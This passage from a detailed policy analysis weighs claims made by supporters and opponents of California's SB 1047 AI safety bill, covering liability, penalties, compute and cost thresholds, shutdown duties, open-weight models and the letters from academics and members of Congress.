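Wiener and a16z also disagreed about lawsuits, and here a16z had the stronger case. Wiener denied that the bill created new liability for startups. Under tort law, which covers negligence, anyone a model harms can already sue its developer, whatever the company's size. He described the liability in SB 1047 as "profoundly smaller and more narrow", because only the Attorney General could sue under the bill.

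Ramaswamy replied that existing liability was limited too. Most people use software under a contract with the developer, and he cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California case, for the rule that a contract can bar a negligence claim over purely financial losses. The rule does not cover most of the harms the bill addressed. Someone injured in a chemical attack has suffered more than a financial loss and has probably never signed a contract with the company whose model helped the attacker. The rule might matter after a cyberattack, where much of the $500 million in damage could be lost business.

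But Ramaswamy was right that the bill went beyond tort law. A negligence claim requires an injury, whereas the California Legislature's text of 3 July made it unlawful to breach any of the safety duties, whether or not anyone had been hurt. It also voided contract terms meant to pass a developer's liability on to customers. Its duties were cumulative with those under other laws, so the victims of a disaster would have kept their own claims while the Attorney General brought a separate case. Wiener himself wrote that existing liability applied with or without SB 1047. The bill's liability may have been narrower than existing liability, but developers of covered models would have faced both.

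He was right about who could sue. Private citizens could not sue under the bill. The 3 July amendments let the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower protections, but left all other enforcement to the Attorney General. But the June text allowed a court to award damages "to persons aggrieved", so victims might have received money from a case the state brought.

Wiener's claim that the Attorney General could sue only "if a catastrophe then occurs" was wrong. His own May letter had mentioned a power to act against imminent threats, and the bill's text of 5 June went further. It allowed injunctions, including orders to delete a model, only in cases of death, bodily harm, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but none of these had to amount to a catastrophe. The paragraph on civil penalties had no such limit. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection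 Committee read the bill the same way in June, explaining that the other remedies depended on harm or an imminent risk and listing the penalty separately. From 2026, a company that trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol could therefore have owed a large penalty even if nothing had gone wrong. Legislators changed this in August by limiting the penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

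The amendments of 5 June based the maximum penalties, 10 and 30 per cent, on computing cost alone. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Before the amendments, the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model apart from labour, usually a larger figure. The committee's staff still described the older basis on 18 June. Ramaswamy called the penalties "massive". They were large compared with most regulatory fines, but they applied to companies that had already spent at least ten times the maximum first penalty on a single training run. Damages, which depended on the harm rather than the developer's budget, could have cost a company far more.

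### Proving that a model "can't possibly" be misused

Midha also said the bill required developers "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities it listed. He called this an impossible standard because nobody can prove a negative.

The bill did not set that standard, which would have been impossible to meet. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance", a term that by its definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Midha had little excuse for missing this, because the new $100 million cost condition came up in his interview, and Wiener had added it in the same set of amendments as the definition.

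He had a slightly better case under the bill's text before 5 June. A developer that wanted the exemption then had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, which someone might loosely paraphrase as proving that the model could not be misused. Lovely was therefore wrong to write that the bill "only ever asked" for reasonable assurance. But even the older wording included "reasonably", and the exemption was optional by then.

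Midha's objection to liability for modified models was more serious. The developer's assurance had to account for what other people might do to the model after its release, including fine-tuning it. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, who strongly supported the bill, saw the same problem. Under the version they analysed, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computation as its original training. The staff described this as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model up to that point, and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

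They roughly compared GPT-4's training data with the amount needed to change a model through fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. If so little additional training can change a model, a developer can hardly test for everything that others might do with far more.

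The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027, which left the problem in place until then. The wording of the standard made the problem less severe. A developer had to give reasonable assurance about modified copies, and could argue that it had done so if it had tested the obvious modifications and built in sensible safeguards. But it could not have known in advance how much testing a court would consider enough.

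### The removal of the perjury clause

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next printed version to 19 August. A senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance, now addressed to the Attorney General. According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced the criminal penalty.

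Brookings thought that removing the perjury penalty might make little practical difference, because prosecutors rarely win perjury cases. It expected a larger effect from replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard developers had to meet. "Reasonable assurance" had probably required more of developers, while courts had been interpreting "reasonable care" for centuries, so the change would probably make safety work less rigorous and the law more certain. Brookings also suggested that misrepresentations of "reasonable assurance" had helped to get it removed. That is plausible, but opponents had also made a sound case that the term was vague.

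Two major trade groups did not repeat the claim about criminal penalties in their letters to Newsom the following month. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition on 6 September, acknowledged the change to the perjury provision but counted it among amendments "at the edges of the bill". The National Venture Capital Association (2024), writing on 12 September, referred only to "significant liability risks".

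The Chamber's letter did keep the claim about guarantees, saying that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". It compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone built around their engine. This was less accurate in September than it would have been in June. Under the final text, liability would have depended on culpability, because a court would have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The Chamber also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model without totally eliminating the possibility of a catastrophe. Under negligence law, it can be reasonable to sell other dangerous products without eliminating the risk. Carmakers know that some of their customers will kill people, and courts do not treat selling cars as negligent for that reason alone.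 It was still uncertain what courts would have expected of an AI developer, because no court had yet applied the standard to a harm of this kind.

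## The claims about startups and open-source models

In his letter of 1 July, Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that startups "aren't covered by the bill". A month later, a16z replied with a list of objections, the first of which was that SB 1047 did cover startups.

### Who counted as a developer

Most of the bill's safety duties fell on the "developer" of a covered model. The 5 June text defined a developer broadly, as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, but excluded end users, companies that built applications on other people's models, and businesses that supplied computing power. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these exclusions exempted too many companies. They asked whether OpenAI could avoid the bill's duties by buying a computing cluster and training its next model on it.

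The committee's amendments, in print from 20 June, narrowed the definition of a developer to companies that trained a new covered model or fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on that scale made a company the developer of a new covered model. A startup that built a product on someone else's model was not a developer unless its fine-tuning reached that threshold.

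Ramaswamy, writing for a16z, read the July text differently. He wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum cost or computing power. He was right that the definition included even small modifications, but wrong about who had to comply. The bill placed the duties on the developer of the original model and none on the person who modified it.

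### The $100 million threshold

Ramaswamy also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on computing power and data for training. But the threshold applied to each model separately and counted only the cost of computing power at cloud prices, not the cost of data. His evidence was how much startups had raised for training, not how much they had spent on a single model. A startup with $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of its money on one training run to reach the threshold.

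A few young companies do spend on that scale, and the bill would have covered them. Wiener's statement that it did not cover startups was therefore too strong, since the bill exempted cheaper models, not young or small companies.

Wiener was also wrong to say that only models costing more than $100 million were covered. As Ramaswamy pointed out, the July text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener mentioned large-scale fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter, but left it out when he told startups that they were safe. The omission mattered little at first, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $30 million at the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, one dollar per 10^18 operations.

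The fine-tuning threshold could have mattered more from 2027, when the proposed Frontier Model Division would have gained the power to change both computing thresholds. The bill set some limits on this power, although Ramaswamy complained that it had no guardrails. The division had to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and aim at the models that posed the greatest risk. It could not change the $100 million figure. But nothing in the July text stopped it from setting the fine-tuning threshold low enough to reach a small company, and the committee's staff had already given it a reason to, by showing that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model. The August amendments closed this gap by also requiring that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a supporter's guide to the amended bill, described both the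 computing and cost conditions correctly.

### Counting the models

SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models trained from scratch and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. To show that the bill would soon cover many startups, a16z applied the lower threshold to models trained from scratch. It counted at least three above 3 × 10^25: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. It then forecast that the number would "at least triple within the year". According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 by July, so there was also no covered model for anyone to fine-tune, and the bill applied to none of the released models.

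The growth rate that a16z cited is more useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had found that the computation used to train notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the 3.3-fold increase from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations takes about ten months, so the first covered model would have arrived around June 2025. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 used less computation, roughly 10^25 operations. Starting from that level, the same growth would take about 20 months, and the first covered model would have arrived in early 2026.

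A model crossed the threshold a little before both dates. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, and Epoch AI estimated that its training had taken several times 10^26 operations. Most leading laboratories do not publish how much computation they use in training, so any count of the models above the threshold since then depends on outside estimates. xAI complicates both sides' arguments about startups, because it was less than two years old when it released Grok 3 but had raised billions of dollars, some of it from a16z.

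Ramaswamy was thus right that 10^26 operations would not stay out of reach for long. He also argued that Moore's Law made it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover a large number of startups, but this does not follow. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill, because it covered only models that cost more than a set dollar amount to train.

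He compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern smartphone. Those controls measured only a machine's speed, so ordinary devices eventually exceeded the limit. The California bill also had a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which a startup cannot reach merely because chips have improved. The European Union's AI law is closer to what he feared. The committee's staff noted that its comparable threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

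### Ordinary software

The same thresholds address the warning in Y Combinator's letter that the bill could cover ordinary software, such as Google's search algorithm and social media recommendation algorithms. A recommendation algorithm fits the bill's broad definition of artificial intelligence, but a company would have had duties only if it trained one above both thresholds. That company would have been Google or Meta, not one of the startups that signed the letter. It would have had to test whether its recommendations could help cause mass casualties, which would probably have taken little time.

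### The shutdown duty

Y Combinator also warned that the shutdown and testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run the model on their own computers, and the company that published it cannot shut it down. If the law required the company to be able to shut down every copy, the company could not legally publish the weights.

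Before June, the bill's wording supported this fear. A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which would include a stranger who had downloaded a copy. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected to this version of the bill, which also covered models with "similar performance" to those above the computing threshold. It accepted that the bill was not aimed at open-source development, but argued that the shutdown requirement would seriously harm it.

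Wiener later wrote that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivative models they no longer controlled. He may have intended this, but a developer's lawyer reading the spring text could not have relied on that intention.

Wiener's amendments of 5 June limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also exempted any model offered under a licence that was not granted "on a discretionary basis" or negotiated separately. An open-source licence fits that description because anyone can accept it without asking. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, linked the change to worries that only closed models could comply with the duty, in its article *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily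 difficult to interpret". That was fair, since the new sentence exempted open-source models without mentioning them.

The Assembly privacy committee replaced this language two weeks later. Under its version, a full shutdown meant stopping any of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model rather than into the model itself.

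a16z found a flaw in the new list. The words "controlled by a developer" appeared only in the last item, so Ramaswamy concluded that developers still had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether they controlled it or not. Courts do often assume that legislators mean something by including words in one item and leaving them out of another. But he overlooked another definition. The bill classed even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer therefore came under the last item, and the developer had to be able to stop it only if the developer controlled it.

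Wiener's reading was better, but a company deciding whether to publish a $100 million model would not want to rely on a chain of definitions. The bill's final text removed the doubt by applying the words "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. Opponents who still said in September that the bill required a kill switch for downloaded models were describing an outdated version.

Ramaswamy also objected that the shutdown duty would require a kill switch in every model, because developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered. That uncertainty would probably have affected few companies, since a company knows roughly how much computing power it has reserved before it starts a training run. A company planning to spend $5 million would not spend $100 million by accident.

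He also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. This would be a serious problem if developers had to put a hidden off switch inside each model, but the bill did not specify how a shutdown should work. A developer could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers.

Startups did face one risk from shutdowns. Ramaswamy noted that a business built on a covered model could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General had the model shut down. The risk was greatest for customers of closed models, who use them through the developer's servers. A startup running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it, because the developer's shutdown would not have affected that copy. In this respect, the bill gave startups a reason to prefer open models.

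### Responsibility for modified copies

The amendments on shutdown did not settle a developer's responsibility for copies it could no longer control. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Yet the bill made the original developer answerable for the risks of modified copies, which was the opponents' strongest argument about open models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress publicly defended open-source models in August.

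Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to legislators on 8 August with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share them (Mozilla, 2024). They asked legislators to divide responsibility for managing risk among everyone involved in developing AI, according to what was technically feasible and how each party affected users. They objected that developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". For example, they wrote, the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

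The word processor example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. SB 1047 was about mass casualties and losses of at least $500 million, and a word processor gives a criminal little more help than a pencil would. The July text did give the worry some basis, though. Until June, the bill had counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee's staff removed that test because it excused too much. Under it, a stabbing spree by a robot might not have counted, since the robot's creator could have used a knife instead. The replacement excluded harms from publicly accessible information, but otherwise required only that a model "enabled" a harm, without specifying how much the model had to contribute.

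The final text required that the model "materially" enable the harm. It also excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favourable to the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. That test would protect the maker of a word processor. It would also help a model's developer if an attacker had supplied all the dangerous knowledge through fine-tuning and could have used any other model just as well, but not if the model itself had supplied the knowledge.

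Mozilla had better grounds for asking that responsibility be divided. The bill transferred responsibility to a company that modified a model heavily enough, but the threshold for this changed several times.

| Version of the bill | When a fine-tuned copy stopped being the original developer's derivative |
|---|---|
| Before 5 June | Never |
| 5 June | After fine-tuning with more than 25 per cent of the original computation |
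| 20 June and 3 July | Above 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text | Above 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million |

The June change made little difference for a model just over the 10^26 threshold. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, responsibility would have transferred after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, about an eighth of the earlier 2.5 × 10^26. Few companies that fine-tune open models would have reached even the lower figure, so when someone modified a covered model, responsibility would nearly always have stayed with the company that published the original.

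Under the 5 June version of the bill, developers had to set "reasonable requirements" for those who made derivative models, which in practice would have meant licence terms. Later versions dropped this clause, leaving downstream companies with no safety duties under the bill unless they became developers themselves.

### What a developer owed after release

Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could be responsible for a copy of its model without having to control it. The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled. The security and incident-reporting duties applied to those and to the covered model itself. For copies in other people's hands, the important duties came before release, when the developer's tests and safeguards had to account for what others might do to the model.

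A developer would not have breached the law merely because nobody can recall published weights. Compliance would have depended on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen before publishing them. Critics could still object that a court would judge this after a disaster, when the danger would look more obvious than it had at the time.

These duties were worded identically for open and closed models, but they would have been heavier for open ones. The bill's definition of a post-training modification expressly included removing a model's safeguards. Suppose a company has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents. If the model stays on the company's servers, the refusals give some protection, and the company can block customers who try to get around them. If the company publishes the weights, it must expect someone to remove the refusals and consider what the model could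 do without them.

Whether a company could publish a model's weights would have depended on what the model could do without its safeguards. If it provided only information that an ordinary person could find online, the company could release it with little legal risk. If it could give an attacker substantial new help, reasonable care would probably have required the company to keep the weights private, because no safeguard now in common use would reliably survive publication. The bill would therefore have blocked some open releases. Wiener was right that it was not an effective ban on open models, but his letter did not mention that the most dangerous ones might have to stay closed.

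Supporters could regard that as the bill's purpose, since an irreversible mistake calls for more care beforehand. Uncertain cases would have been the bigger problem. A company with ambiguous test results would have risked a penalty by publishing its model and nothing by keeping it closed. Cautious lawyers would have recommended keeping it closed, even when a court would later have found publication reasonable. This could have hurt the startups that relied on free models, as they feared. It is hard to say how often this would have happened, because no open-weight model covered by the bill existed when the Legislature voted.

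### How supporters replied

MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), a news report from early September, quoted a critic who thought the bill could slow or stop the release of open-source models, or even their training. Wiener told MLex that if someone tweaked an open-source model into what was effectively a different one, responsibility would pass from the original developer to that person. This was true only above the fine-tuning threshold. The original developer remained responsible for models with smaller changes, which is what the word "tweaks" suggests.

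In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published in *The Nation* on 30 August, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) defended the bill. According to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), he argued that the backlash rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of the bill's targets. He compared it to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it did nothing about floods. This is a good answer to critics who opposed SB 1047 for ignoring other dangers from AI, but not to Mozilla, which objected to how the bill treated the danger it did address.

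Wiener had also told Y Combinator and a16z that the bill offered protections for open source, pointing to an advisory committee on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the Frontier Model Division. Ramaswamy replied for a16z that none of this protected anyone, and that the committee's guidelines could only add to the burden on open models. He was right that the bill gave the developer of a covered open-weight model no exemption or lighter standard. His fear about the guidelines was less convincing, because the committee had little to do with the models he was worried about. It was to write testing guidelines for open models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm, and to advise on incentives such as tax credits for open models that the bill did not cover.

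Mozilla still opposed the bill after the August amendments. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem" and to look for alternatives that dealt with concrete risks. By then legislators had replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard, which Mozilla's letter had called open-ended, but the original developer was still responsible for most modified copies of a model.

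### Three startups

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered it, and a startup's fine-tuned version would not have been a covered model derivative. Neither company would have had any of the bill's safety duties for that version, although both could still have been sued for negligence under existing law. The same was true for every startup that fine-tuned a publicly released model in the summer of 2024.

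Suppose Meta has released a larger model, above both thresholds, and a startup spends $2 million on fine-tuning it. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that buys 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the amount that would make the startup a developer, so the startup has no safety duties. Before releasing the weights, Meta should have tested whether such changes could make its model dangerous, and taken reasonable care to prevent that. Meta does not have to be able to shut down the startup's copy.

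The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, that clause excludes a $2 million fine-tune, so Meta might not be responsible for the startup's copy. The copy could still count as a derivative under a separate clause on models combined with other software. The wording was probably a drafting error, since it is hard to see why legislators would have wanted to exempt the cheapest modifications, and a court might have read the $10 million as part of the upper limit. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech misread the clause, describing derivatives as models fine-tuned with "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill set that figure as a maximum.

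Finally, suppose the startup spends $12 million. This meets the dollar condition, but the startup becomes a developer only if it also uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25, so the startup still has no safety duties and Meta remains responsible for the modified copy. The price would have to fall to 40 cents per 10^18 operations for $12 million to buy enough.

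If it did, the startup would be the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as Meta. Those duties would start with a written safety protocol before fine-tuning and continue after release with yearly audits. The startup's cloud provider would have to record its identity and keep the records for seven years. Meta would no longer be responsible for the startup's model as a derivative, but it would keep its duties for its own model and for all copies that others had changed less.

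## Academics and members of Congress against the bill

Until August 2024, most of the bill's public opponents were companies, investors or groups that represented them. In the first three weeks of that month, a famous Stanford professor, researchers from across the University of California and nine Democratic members of Congress also came out against the bill. Opponents could now cite people with no obvious business reason to object, although critics soon questioned whether the professor had such a reason.

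### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, criticized SB 1047 in a Fortune op-ed on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024). She predicted that the bill would punish developers, including "budding coders and entrepreneurs", for uses of their models that nobody could foresee. She also wrote that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source software and that the bill would cripple academic research.

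The bill's text in print that day, dated 3 July, does not support Li's first two predictions as she put them. A budding coder would have had no safety duties unless they paid for a training run far beyond any beginner's means, and the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside a developer's control. Li also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but a new model had to exceed both.

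Li's argument about universities was better. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, so they would suffer if companies stopped releasing them, even though the bill placed no requirements on students. Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she worried that they might cross it if governments invested more in public research. Crossing it would take more than $100 million of computing for a single model. She called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, the bill's plan for it.

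### Other academic opponents

On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) publicised Li's op-ed and a statement signed by AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, including professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. The signatories called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", objected to the "unscientific nature" of forecasting AI risks and measuring dangerous capabilities, and argued that the bill's concessions to open-weight models were inadequate. Researchers at Caltech signed a separate letter.

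CalChamber's summary of the bill in the same article included an outdated requirement that developers make "a positive safety determination" before training a model. That requirement was no longer in the bill by June.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, wrote a post against the bill on X that more than a million people viewed, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. He told the station that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He added that having fewer open models would make AI less safe because fewer researchers would be able to find their flaws.

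Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, also wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, opposed the bill too.

About 80 academics who supported the bill answered the argument for regulating applications in a letter to Newsom. Russell, Yu and colleagues asked in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause massive damage. A rule for applications works well for a hospital or a bank, which can be fined or sued, but it does little to stop someone already willing to commit mass murder. The company that built the model may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack.

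### What a financial tie shows

Lovely objected that Li had not disclosed a16z's investment in her new AI company, which he described as a $1 billion business. The op-ed does not mention a16z or the company, and Fortune's note beside it describes Li only as a computer scientist.

Such a tie is a reason to check an argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Li's claim about the kill switch is wrong because the bill's text contradicts it, and her point about students depends on whether companies would stop releasing their models. Neither depends on who funds her company. The investment also does not show why she opposed the bill. a16z may have backed her partly because she already shared its views, and Lovely produced no evidence that the firm had asked her to write.

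Disclosure matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Most of Fortune's readers had not read SB 1047, so they relied on Li's standing as an independent scholar, and the investment was relevant to that standing. Readers could more easily allow for LeCun's position because his employer and its practice of giving away its Llama models were both well known.

There is reason to check the claims of supporters such as Stuart Russell too, because they had commitments of their own. Russell directs a Berkeley centre devoted to making AI safe for people, and a law addressing catastrophic risks would have raised the standing of his field.

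### The researchers who backed the bill

The day after Li's op-ed, professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Russell wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of the bill. Bengio and Hinton had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported the letter as an exclusive for TIME in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

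*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The professors pointed out that the bill required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe. They warned that some of the dangers could emerge within years rather than decades. They described the bill's reach more accurately than Wiener had, writing that training a covered model was too expensive "for all but the largest startups".

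One of their arguments was that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument was weak because a company would have had to pay for tests, lawyers and yearly audits whether or not the risks were real.

The larger group's letter to Newsom supported the bill but made it sound milder than it was, whereas Li had made it sound harsher. The letter listed a catastrophe as one of the conditions for a developer to owe damages, but the final text also allowed penalties without one.

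The letters cannot show which view was more common among AI researchers, because neither side surveyed the field. Berkeley researchers signed on both sides.

### Five interventions from Congress

Opposition in Congress began with Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly. Four more interventions followed within two weeks.

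| Date (August 2024) | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Lofgren | Wiener | Set the bill aside for further study |
| 13 | Ro Khanna | The public | Start with labelling, privacy and antitrust |
| 15 | Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa | Newsom | Veto the bill if it passes |
| 16 | Nancy Pelosi | The public | Look to Li for a better path |
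| 19 | Lofgren and Eshoo | Robert Rivas, Speaker of the Assembly | Do not pass the bill in its current form |

Khanna, whose district was also in Silicon Valley, said he agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation. *Silicon Valley Reps*, a post on the San Jose opinion site Opportunity Now, reproduced much of his statement. He feared that the bill would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, but did not say which provision would do so. He proposed clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and action against monopolies, which might be good policy but would not stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid.

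The eight members who wrote to Newsom admitted that their letter was "somewhat unusual". The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with major amendments the same day, according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a republished San Francisco Chronicle article. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) therefore wrote again, this time to Rivas, acknowledging that Wiener had made "great improvements" but still opposing the bill.

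The two members said they had "consulted extensively" with the Science Committee's Democratic staff, whom they described as mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. Their conclusion rested "in no small part" on that advice. They said the staff had in turn talked to academics, government agencies, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capitalists and civil society groups. Arguments from industry could have reached the two members this way, but so could arguments from civil society. Most members of Congress rely on expert staff for technical subjects, but this means the signatures on these letters were not the result of several separate investigations.

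Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico reported that she might have a personal motive, because Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi told KQED on 29 August that her position had "nothing to do with elections". The possible contest gave her a motive, but it is not evidence that she acted on it.

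### Immature tests and the NIST guidance

Lofgren mainly argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standard test that could show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill made liability depend on the answer. In their later letter, she and Eshoo added that researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions.

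This was a serious objection, and the usual reply was incomplete. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi argued that society should not wait for perfect information, and that leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would run such tests. Those promises show that companies could run tests, but not that the tests worked.

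The final bill's standard of reasonable care gave supporters a better answer. Courts judge care by what was possible at the time, so a company could hardly be found negligent for not using a test that nobody had invented. Russell, Yu and colleagues similarly praised the bill for not prescribing any particular method, so that its requirements could change as the science advanced. Companies would still have had to guess what a court would accept, which was harder because the science was immature.

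A footnote in the letter to Rivas undermines the letter's argument. Lofgren and Eshoo cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo as having "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score tests, and that the same abilities can appear to improve smoothly and predictably under other measures. If they are right, dangerous abilities should be easier to predict, which favours testing for them.

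In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren also wrote that the bill required companies "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and from NIST, the federal standards institute, and that this guidance "does not yet exist". Wiener disputed this on 11 August, but the eight members repeated the claim about NIST to Newsom four days later. Gandhi called the claim "incorrect on two counts", because the bill did not require adherence and NIST had released guidance in July.

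Gandhi was right that developers would not have had to follow NIST guidance and industry practice, at least under the final text, which required them only to consider both. But the practical difference was smaller than he implied, because a company that ignored NIST's advice might have had to justify that decision to a court weighing whether it had taken reasonable care.

Wiener was more accurate than Lofgren or Gandhi about whether the guidance existed. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that NIST had "not yet issued final guidance" but had recently published a detailed draft on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models. He also cited a July NIST document that identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern and recommended testing for such capabilities. Lofgren was therefore wrong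 to suggest there was nothing to follow, and Gandhi did not mention that the guidance on misuse was only a draft.

The claim had spread by then. On 9 August the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition, saying that companies would have to comply with voluntary advice from industry and with "the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not yet exist". NIST was founded in 1901, and the chamber had introduced the error by accident when it shortened Lofgren's sentence. Lofgren and Eshoo left both the claim about NIST and Lofgren's complaint about kill switches out of their letter to Rivas.

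### Speculative and demonstrated harms

Li, Khanna and the members of Congress who wrote letters about the bill complained that it ignored harms AI was already causing, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Lofgren also listed discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models leading to mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already a problem in Californian communities.

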